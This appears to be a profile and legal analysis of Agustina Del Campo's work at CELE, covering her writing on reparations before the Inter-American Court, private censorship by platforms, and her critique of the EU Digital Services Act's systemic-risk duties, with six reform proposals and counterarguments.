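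In June she took part online in a consultation held by Irene Khan, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, about Khan's latest report. That month CELE also sent Khan's office a written contribution for a report on threats to free expression online and content moderation. CELE records that Del Campo attended both consultations but not what she argued, so her influence on either body cannot be traced.

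In February 2025, Del Campo, a critic of risk-based regulation of speech, joined a panel at RightsCon, an international digital-rights conference in Taipei. Ofcom, the British regulator for broadcasting, telecommunications and online safety, ran the panel, which discussed whether managing risk was becoming a global norm for governing online content. Owen Bennett, Ofcom's head of international online safety, was also on the panel. At the same conference, Del Campo attended a workshop on how social media platforms share revenue with the people who post on them, and whether common standards of transparency should apply.

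In July she and Álvarez Ugarte spoke about regulating large technology companies at the annual conference in Brasília of ICON•S, an international society of public law scholars. She was also a discussant there on a panel about states and the power of platforms.

CELE continued to advise the Inter-American system in 2026, submitting *Contribución del Centro de Estudios en Libertad de Expresión a la Consulta* (2026) on 2 March to a consultation on how artificial intelligence affects human rights in the Americas. The submission is in the centre's name and does not involve a new appointment for Del Campo.

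## Main publications, from reparations to platform regulation

Del Campo's longest publication is *International Law and Reparations* (2018), an 897-page book written with Grossman and Trudeau. It examines the Inter-American Court's decisions under Article 63 of the American Convention, which governs reparations. Reparations were also the subject of her 2007 talk at the Washington College of Law.

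The book examines who counts as an injured party, what makes a remedy fair, and whether a court can ever restore victims to their position before the violation. Besides awarding money, the Court orders states to establish the truth about what happened, support victims' recovery and make sure the violation does not happen again. The book follows extracts from the decisions with questions and problems, so it can serve as a textbook. It also covers the victims, lawyers, commissioners and judges who shaped the case law. Grossman said in an announcement by the law school, AUWCL, that he wanted to promote an approach centred on victims.

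In an endorsement for the publisher, Pablo Saavedra Alessandri, the Court's secretary, called it the most comprehensive book in English on the subject.

### Early work on Argentine speech law

Before the book appeared, Del Campo had written about speech law in Argentina, some of it with Eduardo Bertoni while he directed CELE. The two examined how the country had decriminalized some speech. They concluded that litigation and activism before the Inter-American system had been effective, and they identified practices that campaigners elsewhere in the region could copy. The reform of Argentina's defamation law after the *Kimel* judgment supports that conclusion.

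Bertoni and Del Campo studied when cases involving crimes against honour belong in the federal courts, including whether a complainant's status as a public official should decide the question. *Current Trends in Argentina's Freedom of Expression Jurisprudence* (Del Campo, 2014) covers the country's case law on speech more generally.

### Private censorship

In December 2017, UN rapporteur David Kaye was collecting views on how companies moderate content. In *Content Moderation and Private Censorship*, Del Campo asked what the Inter-American system could contribute.

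Her argument rests on two features of Article 13. It allows prior censorship only to regulate children's access to public entertainments, and it forbids indirect restrictions on speech, including private controls. In 1985 the Inter-American Court read that second rule together with states' duty to guarantee rights and held that a state can breach the Convention by failing to prevent private controls that stifle the exchange of ideas. The Court had the mass media of the time in mind. Del Campo applied its reasoning to internet companies and concluded that a state might be responsible if it let a platform enforce vague or arbitrary terms of service. She acknowledged that the Inter-American system had no case law on this yet.

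She recommended that a company with one set of global rules start from the most protective regional standard. In her view, states should make sure that companies have clear rules and apply them openly and with due process, and should stop pressing companies to adopt rules that would be abusive under free-expression standards. She added that nobody has a right to a Facebook or Gmail account without accepting the terms.

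The weakest part is her suggestion that a company's removal of a post under its own terms could count as prior censorship. Lawyers had developed that argument for government blocking orders issued before any court had found the content illegal. If it applied to companies too, a discussion forum that deleted insults without going to court might be a censor. Del Campo said states must respect companies' ability to do business, but she did not explain what that means for ordinary moderation.

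In 2019, CELE reprinted the submission in *Internet y derechos humanos III* (Del Campo, 2019), a collection Del Campo edited. Her volume on legislation, *Libertad de expresión e internet* (Del Campo, 2018), had appeared the year before. The 2019 collection has chapters by several researchers on the "right to be forgotten", disinformation and the regulation of services delivered over the internet. Del Campo and Paula Roko wrote its chapter on humour, from comics to memes. They argued that short removal deadlines, like those in Germany's 2017 law on social networks, push companies to automate moderation, and that political satire suffers because software misses the context, symbols and idioms that make it a joke.

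The collection also includes her response to Facebook's plan for an Oversight Board, a body of outside experts to review its moderation decisions. She said that a board of 40 people could not represent 2.7 billion users, and advised Facebook not to promise that it would. In her view, the board would have to earn legitimacy by deciding fairly, publishing its reasons and reading Facebook's rules consistently alongside human rights law. She thought it could do harm if it replaced the company's already weak internal appeals or interpreted only Facebook's own rules.

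### What the Digital Services Act requires

Her most developed argument about platforms concerns the EU's Digital Services Act. In *Are Risks the New Rights?*, Del Campo, Nicolás Zara and Álvarez Ugarte argue that the law lets European governments influence lawful speech that they could not restrict directly. The article appeared in JIPITEC, a European journal of technology law, in September 2025. Del Campo and Zara had presented a draft in December 2024 at a roundtable in Leuven, Belgium, which is described in CELE's *Risks and Rewards*.

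The DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to look for "systemic risks", meaning broad harms that may come from the design of a service or from the way people use it. Article 34 names four groups of them:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

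Each company assesses the risks of its own service and, under Article 35, must take proportionate measures to reduce them. An outside auditor checks its work every year. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its annual turnover.

Legislators borrowed this method from fields such as environmental and financial regulation. It suits industries that change quickly and where companies know more about their operations than the regulator does. The DSA also took language from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, but those principles are voluntary and cover only risks to human rights, while the DSA is binding and covers four groups of risks, including harm to rights.

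### The authors' objection

Under human rights law, all speech is lawful unless it falls within a narrow exception that allows a state to restrict it. Much of the speech that could damage civic discourse or someone's well-being is lawful. The DSA does not require platforms to remove it, but Del Campo and colleagues think a platform can hardly reduce the risk of such damage without acting on some of that speech.

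A platform may do that voluntarily. The paper gives the example of a site for puppy owners that allows only pictures of puppies, a rule that raises no concern until a government makes it compulsory. If a platform acts because the law requires it to, the law has to pass the three-part test. This position is narrower than the one Del Campo took in 2017, when she suggested that a company's own removals might amount to censorship. It is also easier to defend, because the test was designed for states.

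The DSA does worst on the requirement that a law be clear. The European Court of Human Rights says a law must let people foresee, to a reasonable degree, what their actions may lead to. The DSA does not define systemic risk or make clear whether the "system" is one company, a group of companies or public debate as a whole. The paper cites *What do we talk about when we talk about risk?*, a DSA Observatory essay by Rachel Griffin, who sees deep political conflict over what these concepts mean.

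They accept that the law has legitimate aims and spend little time on that part of the test. Proportionality is harder because human rights law requires a restriction to be the mildest one that would work, while Article 35 requires a measure to be proportionate to the risk. A company that estimates a larger risk can therefore justify a harsher measure. Under the DSA, a platform's conduct is also assessed overall, which makes it difficult to judge any single decision.

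Del Campo and her co-authors expect the fines to make this worse. A company that does too little risks a penalty, but they knew of no company that had been investigated for doing too much. The law requires auditors to have expertise in risk management but not in human rights. Article 34 also doesn't mention governments as a source of risk, although officials may press platforms to take down criticism.

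Drawing on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, they also worry about "symbolic compliance". Companies may create staff positions and procedures that look like respect for rights but change very little.

### An illustration: one demoted post

In a hypothetical case, a user writes a week before an election that the electoral authority is incompetent and that nobody should trust its count. The post is lawful, but the platform ranks it lower as part of its measures against risks to elections, so fewer people see it.

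The three-part test applies only if the demotion can be traced to the state. If it can, the measure probably fails for lack of a clear law, because the user could not have learned from the words "negative effects on electoral processes" that her complaint would be demoted. Protecting an election is a legitimate aim. To show necessity, the government would need evidence of a pressing social need and a reason why a milder measure, such as a link to official information under the post, would not have been enough.

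Risk mitigation starts with the risk to the election rather than the individual post. The platform estimates how likely its service is to undermine trust in the vote and how serious that would be. It finds that posts like this one spread fast, lowers their ranking and measures whether fewer people see them. If the estimated risk is high, the demotion looks proportionate, and the auditor mainly checks whether it worked. Nobody has to consider this particular post unless the user notices the demotion and complains.

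### The case for the law

A defender of the DSA would say that the example leaves out half of the platform's duty. The Article 34 list includes harm to fundamental rights, and freedom of expression is one of those rights. A platform that buries too much lawful criticism therefore creates another risk that it must assess and reduce. Vargas and De Gregorio's *The Transformation of Risk Regulation* describes a wider shift of this kind in European digital policy, from measuring risk by scientific evidence towards measuring it by constitutional values, such as fundamental rights and democracy.

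Del Campo and colleagues reply that this turns rights into one interest among several, whereas the three-part test puts speech first and makes the state justify any limit. They are right that the list sets no order of priority, but it doesn't stop the Commission or a court from setting one. The DSA itself cites the EU's charter of rights, which Del Campo and colleagues acknowledge must be read in line with the European Convention on Human Rights. Enforcement is the more serious problem, because a duty to protect speech will have little effect if nobody checks compliance.

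Supporters also defend the vague wording, arguing that a law needs less precision when it holds companies accountable than when it punishes a speaker, and that companies and regulators can work out the details as they learn. The European Court accepts some vagueness too. This is a good argument when the duty is to test a ranking system or publish data, but it is less convincing in the case of the demoted post, where the uncertainty harms the user.

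The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has argued that platforms handle too much content for anyone to judge their compliance post by post, and that some rate of error is inevitable. The 2025 article takes this argument seriously. In a 2023 essay for Carnegie, Del Campo had asked whether the volume, speed and accessibility of online content can be harms in their own right. The 2025 article recommends that lawmakers debate that question openly, instead of dealing with it indirectly through risk.

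Comparison with the period before the DSA also supports the defence. Platforms were already demoting lawful posts, and the law now guarantees users an internal complaint process and access to an outside dispute body, which the authors welcome. Every ranked feed must place some posts below others, so it is hard to say what an untouched post would look like.

The article's prediction of excessive removal is based on companies' incentives, and it gives no figures on how much lawful speech has disappeared because of the DSA. The first company reports, published in November 2024, mostly listed policies the companies already had. This fits the worry about symbolic compliance, but relabeling old policies does not increase removals. The objection to the unclear wording holds whether or not removals have increased.

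### Six proposals

The authors followed up with a second paper, which appeared in July 2025, before the journal published the first. Del Campo, Zara and Álvarez Ugarte (2025), in *Reclaiming Human Rights for Platform Governance*, look for repairs that would not require Parliament to rewrite the law. They propose that:

1. The Commission should publish a working definition of systemic risk.
2. It should clarify and narrow the individual risks. The authors accept the groups on illegal content and fundamental rights, but object to the other two because they cover so much lawful speech.
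3. Regulators and companies should read the terms through human rights treaties. "Protection of minors", for instance, would refer to the Convention on the Rights of the Child.
4. Companies should explain why a milder measure would not do, and show that they treat lawful and illegal content differently. Proportionality would depend on how far a measure restricts a right, not on the size of the risk.
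5. Companies should publish the data behind their reports, and the Commission should release more than press statements about its cases.
6. Companies should report state pressure as a risk. Google and Wikimedia already included states as a source of risk in their 2024 reports.

The paper has stronger evidence of official pressure than the first. In 2024 Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, wrote to Elon Musk about potentially harmful content before Musk broadcast a conversation with Donald Trump. The Commission's election guidelines that year asked platforms to act on disinformation and extremist content, whether or not it was lawful. A company that departs from the guidelines has to prove its own measures work equally well. This makes it easier to link a demotion like the one in the example to the state.

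Martin Husovec, another scholar of the DSA, argues that for lawful content the Commission may require only measures that are neutral about what a post says, such as limits that apply to all posts alike. Del Campo and colleagues agree that the Commission cannot cross what he calls a red line, but they doubt that neutrality is always enough to justify a measure. People have a right to speak, so a design that discourages lawful speech needs a much better justification than a city needs to discourage driving by replacing car lanes with cycle lanes, since nobody has a fundamental right to a fast commute.

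The proposals on openness and state pressure look the most practical, since companies and the Commission could adopt them without settling what systemic risk means. Narrowing the list of risks is harder, because if the groups on elections and well-being covered only what a state may prohibit, they would add little to the group on illegal content. Parliament presumably listed them separately for a reason. The authors admit that the proper way to fix a vague law is to make it precise. They also concede that human rights are vague in places, but think decades of case law give people a shared language for arguing about them.

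### Recent writing and an interview

In 2025 Del Campo and Ramiro Álvarez Ugarte published "Trust and Safety's Blindspots", a chapter in a Taylor and Francis collection. "Trust and safety" is the industry's name for the profession that sets and enforces companies' rules on users' behaviour. According to CELE, the chapter gives a Latin American view of how the field emerged and of its difficult relationship with human rights.

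*What we can and cannot expect from the exercise of public functions*, a newer paper Del Campo co-wrote with González Mama, Zara and others, widens the argument beyond Europe. It observes that platforms now make rules, judge disputes and enforce the results, much as states do. This began as voluntary self-regulation, but the paper argues that governments now require it, handing quasi-public functions to profit-seeking companies without the safeguards that bind a state. The paper is undated, but it is number 75 in a CELE series that had reached 66 in July 2025, so it may well be from 2026.

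She wrote two columns in 2025 for *La Silla Vacía*, a digital news outlet. The July column was about *desacato*, the offence of insulting public officials, which is closely related to the offence for which Usón was imprisoned. The November column, written with Francesca Chocano, was about how easily efforts to protect women can silence criticism.

The tension between protecting a group and protecting speech had come up in 2023, when Cindy Cohn, EFF's executive director, interviewed Del Campo at a conference in Costa Rica. Cohn asked how Del Campo, as a feminist from Argentina, responds to the charge that free speech is a white Western concept. Del Campo said that the association probably explains some of the idea's current unpopularity. But she said that not long ago, conservative regimes in much of Latin America had made it impossible even to raise many demands that are now mainstream, and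 that women, indigenous people and others gained a hearing because someone had fought for their freedom to speak. She added that "the fact that we're winning doesn't mean we'll always be."

In her answer, Del Campo discusses who has benefited from free speech, which is a better question than where the idea originated. She does not address the complaint that the same freedom protects people who abuse the groups that have benefited. She sees free speech as the power to bring unpopular ideas into the mainstream, and she wants online speech to follow the same principles as offline speech.
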